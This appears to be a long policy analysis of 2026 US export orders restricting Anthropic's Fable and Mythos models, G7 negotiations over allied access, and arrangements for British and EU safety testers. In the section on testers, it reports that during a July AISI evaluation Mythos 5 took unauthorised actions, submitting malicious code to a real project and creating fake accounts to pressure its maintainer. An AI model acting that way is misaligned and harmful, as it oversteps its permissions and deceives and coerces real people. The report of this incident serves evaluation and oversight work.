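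Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government: the model's answers might themselves be the technology being exported. Export law covers some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, those instructions are arguably information needed to develop a controlled item, and the user has plainly received them.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter targeted the two models by name, not a class of answers. The answers that worried officials also did not yet exist, and BIS has held that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. The theory also could justify blocking the small share of answers that help someone build an attack tool, but it does not obviously apply to a foreigner who wants help with a cover letter.

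### Is answering a prompt an export?

The department could call hosted access an export by saying that Anthropic sends the model abroad whenever someone in Paris uses it. It could also say that Anthropic releases the model to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

BIS's past advice contradicts both. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its regulations. Mayer Brown reads these two opinions and another from 2011 as a consistent position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter, and companies had relied on them for years.

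An advisory opinion lacks the force of a statute, and BIS could reverse it, but the agency's formal rules also define "release" and "deemed export" narrowly. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Its definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if handing over object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why showing someone the program's answers would be.

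The department will probably respond by citing distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Distillation does transfer ability between models, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models, so the company could hardly deny the danger in court. But because distillation requires bulk querying, the natural remedy is to limit bulk querying, and the risk is a weak reason to stop a Canadian from asking one question.

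Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which exempts software that its maker has already distributed widely. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible, but it seems weak, because a company that says users never receive the model will struggle to argue that it has distributed the model to the public.

BIS has since been more careful about remote access to chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that in November BIS closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad on chips they were not allowed to buy. The new rule requires a licence for shipping the chips, so BIS does not have to classify the remote use itself as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old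 position but does not entirely overturn it. BIS also invited public comments on the rule, which it did not do for the order against Anthropic.

### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says Lutnick wrote that such users might obtain the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' known hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country and purpose.

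The government can answer that it was worried about diversion, an item reaching someone other than its stated user. A Chinese intelligence officer would probably hide any link to China. If Anthropic can't tell who its users are, a ban limited to the listed countries stops only users who don't hide their connection to them, so a wide ban is a reasonable precaution. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to argue roughly this, and that the argument depends on whether Fable's safeguards were inadequate.

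Nationality is a bad test for diversion, because an officer who can pose as a German can also pose as an American. The order as written required a licence for a real Canadian nurse but did not restrict an account with a fake American identity. It looked like an effective precaution only because Anthropic had to shut out Americans too.

### The best case for acting

Officials had to decide quickly, and the law on hosted models was unclear whatever they chose. Only Fable's safeguards kept the hacking abilities of Mythos from the public. On this view, Amazon's report was alarming because it suggested the safeguards could fail, even though the flaws it found were trivial. Writing a public rule would have taken months. The order was also temporary from the start. InfoQ (2026) reported that Sacks said within days that the administration hoped to see the problem fixed and Fable back in general release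 "as soon as possible".

Hoefer describes two ways a government can decide which models to control. It can control only those that add to what an adversary can already get, or it can control any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. He thinks critics dismiss the second approach too quickly, because "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". The second approach is also much easier to run, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

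The order against Fable is difficult to defend on either approach. If only new dangers count, Anthropic's tests suggest there was nothing to control, because older models could do everything in Amazon's report. If any dangerous ability counts, GPT-5.5 had the same one and the government left it on sale. The case for restricting Mythos is much stronger, since by Anthropic's own description no other model matched it. Limiting the order to Mythos and asking for a fix to Fable would have been easier to justify.

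A different statute would probably not have helped. The Treasury's sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

### The lawsuit and the bill

Anthropic never sued over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable and employed developers in Canada. It asked the judge to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

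Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

Legion dropped the suit in July, once it had regained access to Fable, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on its claims. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether hosted access to a model is an export. A decision may not come for some time, because a lawsuit takes months and the department can lift an order in weeks.

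Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including the internet, according to the official summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The Senate Banking Committee received the House bill the day after the vote, and by December 2026 there was no sign that it had acted. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

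While the bill is pending, it complicates the government's position. Senator McCormick's office (2025) wrote in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* that the existing act "does not explicitly address remote access". Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought BIS lacked power over remote access, whereas Lutnick assumed in his letter that BIS had it. Courts are usually wary of reading much into a bill that hasn't passed, so this is supporting evidence at most. Even if the bill passed, the government would still have to show that a model is a controlled item and that a rule about military intelligence can apply to everyone.

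### A Canadian at an American hospital

Suppose a Canadian with a work visa but no green card works on the security team of a hospital in Ohio. The hospital had access to both models, Fable through an ordinary subscription and Mythos as a Glasswing partner.

Under the letter of 12 June, a Canadian without a green card who works at a hospital in Ohio is a foreign national. Anthropic needs a licence before she can use either model, even at her desk, because the law would treat her use as an export to Canada. The letter does not cover an American colleague, or a Canadian colleague with a green card, because the regulations treat permanent residents like citizens. In practice, all three lose access to both models that evening. The hospital also has to check its other software, because a tool that sends her requests to Fable in the background raises the same problem as a direct login.

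After 26 June, she can use Mythos without a licence if the hospital is named in the annex, because the exemption covers the foreign employees of every organisation listed there. She still can't use Fable. If the hospital isn't listed, nothing has changed for her. A Canadian contractor placed at the hospital by an outside IT firm probably can't use Mythos without a licence even if the hospital is listed, because the exemption covers employees and he works for the IT firm.

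After 30 June she needs no licence for either model. She regains access to Fable on 1 July, when everyone else does. Whether she regains access to Mythos depends on the hospital's place in Glasswing, and her citizenship no longer matters under export law. But another letter could put her back in the position she was in on 12 June, and neither she nor the hospital would get any warning.

### What power the Commerce Department keeps

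Lutnick ended his 30 June letter by reserving the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition is so broad that the requirement could return even if Anthropic kept every commitment. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing it and doesn't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had broken them.

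The department can send the same kind of letter to any other American lab. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could get the next lab to come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that labs that ignore the order's voluntary 30-day review are now aware of them.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds under 0Y521, its holding category for newly controlled items. This would be more orderly, because labs would know in advance which abilities bring a model under the control, and BIS would have to apply the same thresholds to every lab.

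The legal doubts are only a limited check on this power, because a lab that thinks an is-informed letter is unlawful must either refuse to comply and risk prosecution, or comply and sue while its product is off the market. Anthropic had stronger arguments than most companies would have, but it still switched off its models the same evening and negotiated.

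## The G7 proposal and the access allies received

At the G7 summit of 15 to 17 June 2026, allied governments tried to regain access to the models that the United States had just closed to foreigners. The leaders discussed a trusted-partners scheme but left it out of their joint statement. The access that allies are known to have had that summer came through separate deals with the labs.

### Three days at Evian

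The talks began on Monday 15 June, three days after the export order. A diplomat told Reuters that representatives of several countries discussed wider access on the sidelines of the opening dinner, mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick "had talked about the proposal with European diplomats", in a passage quoted by Newsquawk, a financial news service. It is unclear from these accounts who raised the idea. The allies had an obvious motive to do so, but Lutnick had signed the order and could make exceptions to it, so he may well have arrived with an offer.

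Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the proposal would give a "limited number" of partners access to American frontier models. One diplomat, who asked for anonymity because the talks were still going on, said these partners could be countries or companies. None of the diplomats described criteria, a vetting body or a time limit. A White House official neither confirmed the scheme nor ruled it out, saying only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and wanted to deal with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

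How many firms would get access depended heavily on whether the partners were "countries or companies". If France were the partner, one decision could let in thousands of French firms, whereas if the partners were companies, only a few large French banks might get in.

On Wednesday the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and Canada backed them (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The lunch produced nothing binding. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

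Some later accounts treated the alliance and the access scheme as one. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, describes a US-led coalition that would work through a trusted-partner programme, though he calls this only a "reported initiative". The two ideas are separate, since a country could help write common rules without getting access to Mythos, and a bank could have access without any say in the rules. Bitter also notes that the lunch guests included the head of a leading AI company from every G7 country, plus one from India. He takes this as a sign that the allies wanted their own AI industries as well as access to America's.

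### What the leaders signed

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. None is devoted to frontier AI, but the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on it.

In that paragraph, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. The G7 text does not mention access to models, trusted partners or the order of 12 June, so it does not commit the United States to anything on those subjects.

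Elsewhere in the statement the leaders call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that sentence is about energy and other commodities, so it would be weak support for an ally arguing with Lutnick. In a passage closer to the dispute, they promise to look for weak points in "critical technologies", both to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to address "the risk of technology leakage". They were probably thinking of China, but a European worried about American AI could cite the first aim and an American official the second.

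The French president went further when he closed the summit. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) said that frontier models must not fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He announced a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learn about cyber threats. He said this was "exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would finalise it in September. The platform is about standards and information, however, and on access Macron told reporters only that he expected progress in the coming weeks, Stargardter reported.

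### What became of the proposal

Macron's forecast came true within two weeks, though not through the G7. Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June after his own talks with Anthropic. This made the allies' request much less urgent, because a hospital in Lyon, for example, could now use Fable without trusted-partner status. Using Mythos still required a place in Glasswing, as it had before the order.

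After the summer, G7 ministers talked more about testing and incidents. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before their release, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, as a template. Such a board might help governments trust a new model, but it would not oblige a lab to give them access to it.

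The digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on the Evian summit. The Japanese government published a provisional translation of the chair's statement, which *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes in detail. The ministers wanted a coordinated way to identify risks and incidents and to tell one another about them. They discussed setting up a dedicated high-level group, but only as one option.

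The case for such a group is that the G7 divides AI security among four existing groups, for digital policy, national cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries, and a serious incident could concern all four at once. However, none of the four can issue an American export licence or grant access to Anthropic's models, and nothing in 春夏冬's account suggests that the ministers discussed access.

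On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). France and Canada were the only G7 members to sign, and the declaration remained open to others. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all" and commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing non-sensitive test results, and to holding developers to safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Because the United States did not sign, the Commerce Department could have overridden even a firm promise of access with a letter.

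As of 5 December 2026, it is uncertain whether any government has signed a trusted-partners scheme. The G7 leaders' June statement contains no scheme, members or terms, and neither does the ministers' October statement, as reported in Japan. Allies may have reached a private understanding with the US government, which has also not published its August framework. But an ally refused access by a lab or an American official would have nothing in either G7 statement to cite.

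### What allies got from the labs

Anthropic offered places in Project Glasswing. Reuters reported from Evian that Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in "more than 15 countries" before the order. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, written just after the controls ended, instead describes a plan to add 150 organisations across more than 15 countries, which Anthropic and the administration were still carrying out. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its foreign partners on 30 June, so 150 is better read as a target than a count of working accounts.

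Neither report names the countries. South Korea had at least one partner, the telecommunications company that some US officials thought too close to China. It is unclear which organisations, if any, had access to Mythos in Japan, Canada, Australia and India. Attendance at the summit does not indicate access, because Glasswing began before the summit and Anthropic chose its members itself.

The European Union had more success getting access from OpenAI than from Anthropic. In the spring the European Commission welcomed OpenAI's decision to give European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive variant for vetted defenders, according to Tech Brew, a business newsletter. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, said such tools should go to "Europe's many defenders, not just the few". A Commission spokesperson said talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage".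 As far as Tech Brew could tell, no EU government or company had Anthropic's Mythos at that point, although the British government's testing institute did. Anthropic had also just skipped a European Parliament hearing on Mythos's cyber risks, which one Dutch lawmaker called "extremely worrying".

The position had hardly changed by 1 July. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about joining Glasswing, Axios reported.

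The 12 June order cut off less of Europe's access than the alarm at Evian suggested, because it covered Anthropic's two models but not OpenAI's. During the summit, the Financial Times, as quoted by Newsquawk, reported that OpenAI was "in the process of giving access" to NATO and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That wording does not establish whether either of them ever received access.

It is harder to say how good a substitute Europe had. The Financial Times wrote that people considered GPT-5.5 about as advanced as Mythos, while Tech Brew called Mythos more powerful. Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5 supports Tech Brew's view. When Regnier spoke, about 20 companies were already using GPT-5.6, while the EU was pleased to have a variant of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Access to "frontier AI" can lose much of its value in a few months if the agreement covers only one named model.

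The EU was also trying to set up a formal technology dialogue with Washington. In early July a delegation was in the United States to settle the dialogue's scope, how often the two sides would meet and how senior the participants would be. Axios expected the talks to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier said European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The EU had joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, only the week before, and membership had not given it access to Mythos.

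From August 2026, the European Commission could use the EU's AI Act to demand access to models that pose a systemic risk, with fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue or 15 million euros for labs that refuse. This power lets officials examine a model, but it doesn't give a Spanish bank the access it needs to scan its own systems. Tech Brew also questioned whether the labs would comply.

### Countries, organisations or separate deals

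The diplomats at Evian had two designs in mind, a list of countries and a list of organisations. That summer, allies instead had access through a third arrangement, separate deals with labs. The table compares all three for a hosted model.

| Design | Who carries the security risk | How fast it works | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of countries | The lab and the US government, for every user in the country; the ally's government too, if it agrees to vet users | Slow to negotiate, then quick for a great many users | The US government, for a whole country at once; the lab, for any account |
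| List of organisations | The lab and each named organisation; US officials answer for their choices | Weeks for a first batch, then new checks for each addition | The US government or the lab, one organisation at a time |
| Separate deals with labs | Mainly the lab, and the customer under its contract | As fast as the lab likes, unless officials object | The lab, under the contract; the US government, by an order to the lab |

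No allied government appears in the last column of the table. An allied government could leave a scheme, but it could not keep its access if Washington opposed it.

A list of countries is the only one of these designs that would reach many small users. It would also admit the weakest organisations in each listed country. South Korea, a close American ally, would presumably be on any such list, so the telecommunications company that worried US officials would have qualified automatically. Officials would also need a rule on ownership, to decide whether the French subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as French. The US chip rules already handle this by using the location of a company's headquarters.

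Lutnick's letter of 26 June is the best available evidence of how a list of organisations would work. All the organisations on its list were American, and it still took two weeks of talks. A foreign list would probably take longer, because US agencies know less about a Danish water company than about one in Ohio. But a list makes mistakes easier to correct, since officials can remove one doubtful partner without affecting the rest.

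That same ease makes the status less secure for its holders. Cutting off one French bank might attract little attention, but cutting off all of France would cause a diplomatic crisis. This gives allies good reason to prefer a list of countries and Washington good reason to prefer a list of organisations.

Separate deals can move quickly, as OpenAI's offer to the EU did, or hardly at all, as in the EU's talks with Anthropic. The speed depends on what the lab wants. Tech Brew suspected that OpenAI's offer had as much to do with competing against Anthropic as with diplomacy. These deals can also put customers outside them at risk. If concern about the South Korean partner did help prompt the June order, customers worldwide lost Fable partly because of one company that Anthropic had chosen as a partner for a different model.

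If the United States listed Germany, a medium-sized Bavarian savings bank that wanted to scan its payment software could ask Anthropic for Mythos like any American bank. If it listed organisations instead, the bank would probably wait behind Germany's largest banks and its national cyber agency. Under separate deals, the bank might get GPT-5.5-Cyber by proving to OpenAI that it is a genuine defender, but it would have no clear way to get Mythos.

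Combining the first two designs would suit this bank better than using either alone. The German government could nominate and vet organisations, and answer for them if something went wrong, while Washington set the total number and kept a veto. The government that wants the access would then bear some of the risk. No one at Evian appears to have proposed this.

### Why Washington wanted limits and allies wanted in

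Washington's first worry is leaks. Each new partner adds staff and accounts, and a thief could use the model through any one of them. The second worry is diversion, above all to China, which the US government had accused of "industrial-scale" distillation only weeks before the EU got access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

These are good reasons to choose partners carefully, but they apply to American partners too. Lutnick's list gave access to the foreign employees of American organisations while every foreign organisation waited. Officials could reasonably reply that they can inspect and prosecute an American company more easily than one in Seoul or Milan. This would justify slower checks abroad, but it does not explain why the list included no trusted foreign bank or agency.

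President Trump gave a different kind of reason, saying of AI in an interview, "We are leading everybody by a lot," and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. Axios describes an administration that judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race, and that treats models and chips as ways to gain influence. This is weak as a security argument, because a French bank that scans its software with a hosted model never gets the weights and comes no closer to building a rival. It makes more sense as bargaining, because the United States can use access that allies badly want as leverage in talks about digital rules or supply chains, and would lose that leverage under a permanent scheme with published terms.

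The allies argued that their security and America's are hard to separate. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the Evian lunch. Because banks act on instructions from other banks, a thief who breaks into a poorly defended bank in Europe can send payment orders that look genuine to a well-defended one in New York. Germany's central bank had warned in the spring that European governments needed to ask for Mythos to protect their banks, when several American banks were already getting it.

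Allies can solve part of this problem without access to the model, because a German bank can install the same patches as an American one. But no outside patch will fix software the German bank wrote for itself, or mistakes in how it set up its systems. Someone has to examine those systems directly. The allies' case for access is therefore strong for banks, power grids and phone networks that run a lot of their own code, and weaker for a ministry that runs standard office software.

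The argument is also hard to reconcile with a "limited number" of partners. If the network is only as safe as its weakest bank, giving Mythos to the ten strongest does little good. Reaching the weak ones would mean opening hundreds of new accounts, which is what Washington fears. Giving access to a few public bodies that scan on behalf of many others could avoid this, and OpenAI's reported plans for ENISA and NATO could have worked that way. Each body would need skilled staff and permission to inspect other organizations' code, and private banks may not want to show theirs to a public agency.

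Some governments wanted a say in the controls as well as access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards instead of "having something that gets imposed". The US government would find this harder to grant than access, because it can withdraw access to Mythos quickly, but would have to consult its allies first if it had agreed the rules with them.

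## Access for foreign safety testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), until American officials had checked them. The labs give AISI access voluntarily, whereas the European Union can legally demand access and fine labs that refuse.

### What a tester gets

A company that wants to use Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 version of Anthropic's restricted model, applies through one of the lab's verification programmes for cyber or biomedical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Accepted companies use the model for their own work. Safety testers make separate agreements with the lab and may have little time. METR (2026), an American research group that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1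 before its release. Government testers can have longer, because labs have given them access at several stages of a model's development.

Testers also see much more of the model than partners do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving US and UK government testers a range of model versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The company also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the scores its classifiers assigned to each exchange.

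Testers need the versions without safeguards because they can learn very little from a refusal. A model that refuses to write an attack may be unable to write one, or it may have the ability, in which case a clever user might still get the attack out of it. Testers can measure the ability itself with the safeguards off, then turn them on to measure how hard it is to reach.

Testing is itself risky. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests in July 2026 with internet access switched on and some of the labs' safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and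 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm followed, and it has since tightened its test environment.

Testers usually want to publish their findings, and labs want some control over the content. METR drafted the summary of its work on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text. AISI published a 35-page report on its July accident, which was awkward for both the institute and Anthropic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of its results. It is unclear whether a lab could stop AISI from publishing a finding the lab disliked.

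### Britain's voluntary arrangement

Rishi Sunak's government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. A year later, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the work with both labs voluntary and says it included access to non-public tools and details of safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic supplied early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, which AISI used to study whether a model would sabotage safety research.

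Britain had no legal right to this access. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June covered every foreign national, so on its face it shut out AISI's British staff, and the list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. The testers do not seem to have been the intended target, but the episode showed that the United States could stop a foreign safety test by sending an order to the lab.

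### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with the industry, "including Anthropic". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that some in Britain feared a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

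In the same week, OpenAI let AISI test its new model Astra, which OpenAI places in its own "critical" category for cyber capability. The other lab was withholding a comparable model from Britain.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear whether it complied. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) presents the request as the second blow to AISI within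 a month. Neither company answered Kelly's questions.

US officials made the request because they wanted to make sure that US systems were safe before the labs shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that the labs were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

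That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing Astra by then, as they may have. Executive Order 14409 puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners". If AISI counts as one of those partners, the White House was only asking the labs to follow that sequence. AISI can then test a model before release only if the lab leaves enough time between the American review and the public launch.

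The security argument is stronger than British critics may like. A tester with an unprotected model is a tempting target for theft, and in July AISI failed to keep its own tests contained. But officials did not cite that accident in the published accounts, and it would have been a better reason for conditions on how AISI ran its tests than for a rule about who went first.

Nobody has established why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to the White House order. But the press learned of the request more than three weeks after the model came out, and no public account says when the request was made. Another possible explanation is the July accident, after which Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, as Ticong reports. METR got Mythos 5.1 during this time, but it was assessing the model's ability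 to do AI research, so its access doesn't count against that explanation. The government's involvement still seems the more likely cause, because US organisations got a model that AISI didn't, and Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that the change covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it privately.

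Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said he was "very confident" about access to the latest ones. When Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

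His caution seems right. Washington has only withdrawn an objection, so each lab can still choose whether to share a model. Neither government has published terms, so it is unclear whether American testers still go first, how many days AISI gets, or whether it will reliably get versions without safeguards. The arrangement did quickly produce a paper. On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its testing of models before deployment.

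### The European route

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission two powers that AISI lacks. Article 91 lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk.

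The Commission can ask for access to a model to evaluate it, either through the interface that customers' software uses or through other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab about its internal testing and safeguards.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a lab that intentionally or negligently refuses access or gives misleading answers. Under Article 93 it can also require a lab to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

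The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market, so Article 92 looks like a poor basis for demanding an unreleased model. Britain can get a model before release, but its claim is weaker than the EU's and it may lose access at any time.

A lab that offers a model like Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations can also argue that it has not put the model on the European market at all. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as two configurations of a single model, and Fable 5.1 went on general release. The Act regulates models, so the Commission could claim the right to examine the model behind Fable with the safeguards removed. Anthropic could reply that Europeans can buy only the protected version and that the Commission should test what they can buy. The Commission's argument seems stronger,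 since safeguards can fail and the risk depends on the model behind them.

### Why labs prefer a tester that can't fine them

A lab would be least willing to give a regulator the information that helps testers most. Anthropic gave AISI a list of known weaknesses in its safeguards to save the testers time. If it gave the same list to the Commission, officials could use it as evidence that the lab knew of a weakness and sold the model anyway. The Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, but this does not stop it from using what it learns to impose a fine. A sensible company lawyer would therefore advise the lab to tell the Commission only what it asks for.

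The same goes for the daily communication that Anthropic says it kept up with government testers at critical times. Engineers talk much more freely to people who are helping them fix a problem than to people who may be gathering evidence against them.

However, a lab can stop working with a voluntary tester whose findings embarrass it. Anthropic withheld the next version of Mythos within weeks of AISI publishing its report on Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the White House request is a better explanation. But outsiders can't rule out retaliation under a voluntary scheme, whereas a lab that refused the Commission would have to give reasons. The British government also does more than help labs, although AISI itself can't penalise them. According to Butcher, Narayan planned tighter rules for reporting AI-related security breaches at companies that run critical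 infrastructure.

### When EU law demands what US law forbids

Suppose the Commission asks Anthropic for the unprotected model behind a version of Fable on sale in Europe, and the Commerce Department then sends a letter like the one of 12 June, but covering only the unprotected model. Anthropic would risk an EU fine if it refused the Commission's request and US criminal penalties if it complied.

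The developer could apply for an export licence, but the department could refuse or take months to decide. Or it could refuse the Commission and argue that obeying its own government was neither intentional nor negligent. That argument is respectable, though no court has tested it under the AI Act, and it should at least reduce the fine, which must be proportionate. The Commission could respond by ordering the model off the European market, which would punish European customers for a decision made by American officials.

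The Commission may be able to avoid this problem by using its power to appoint independent experts. If it hired American citizens to run the tests inside the United States, no foreign national would have access to the model, and a letter about access would not obviously stop the experts from sending their conclusions to Brussels. The department could treat a Commission official's access as a deemed export even if she ran the same tests in San Francisco, because she would still be a foreign national. The appointed experts would have to leave detailed attack instructions out of their report, because those might be controlled technology. It is unclear whether the Commission would trust a test that its own staff could not repeat.

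The National Cyber Director's office relied on the labs' cooperation in September. An informal request like that would give a lab little excuse for defying a binding European demand. To protect labs from the Commission, American officials would have to issue a formal order, which a lab could challenge in court and allies would see as much more hostile.

### What Britain and Canada can share

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed the AI security partnership they had begun in 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise regular exchanges between AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on what frontier models can do, what risks are emerging and how to test for them. They will also work on common security standards and look into exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations.

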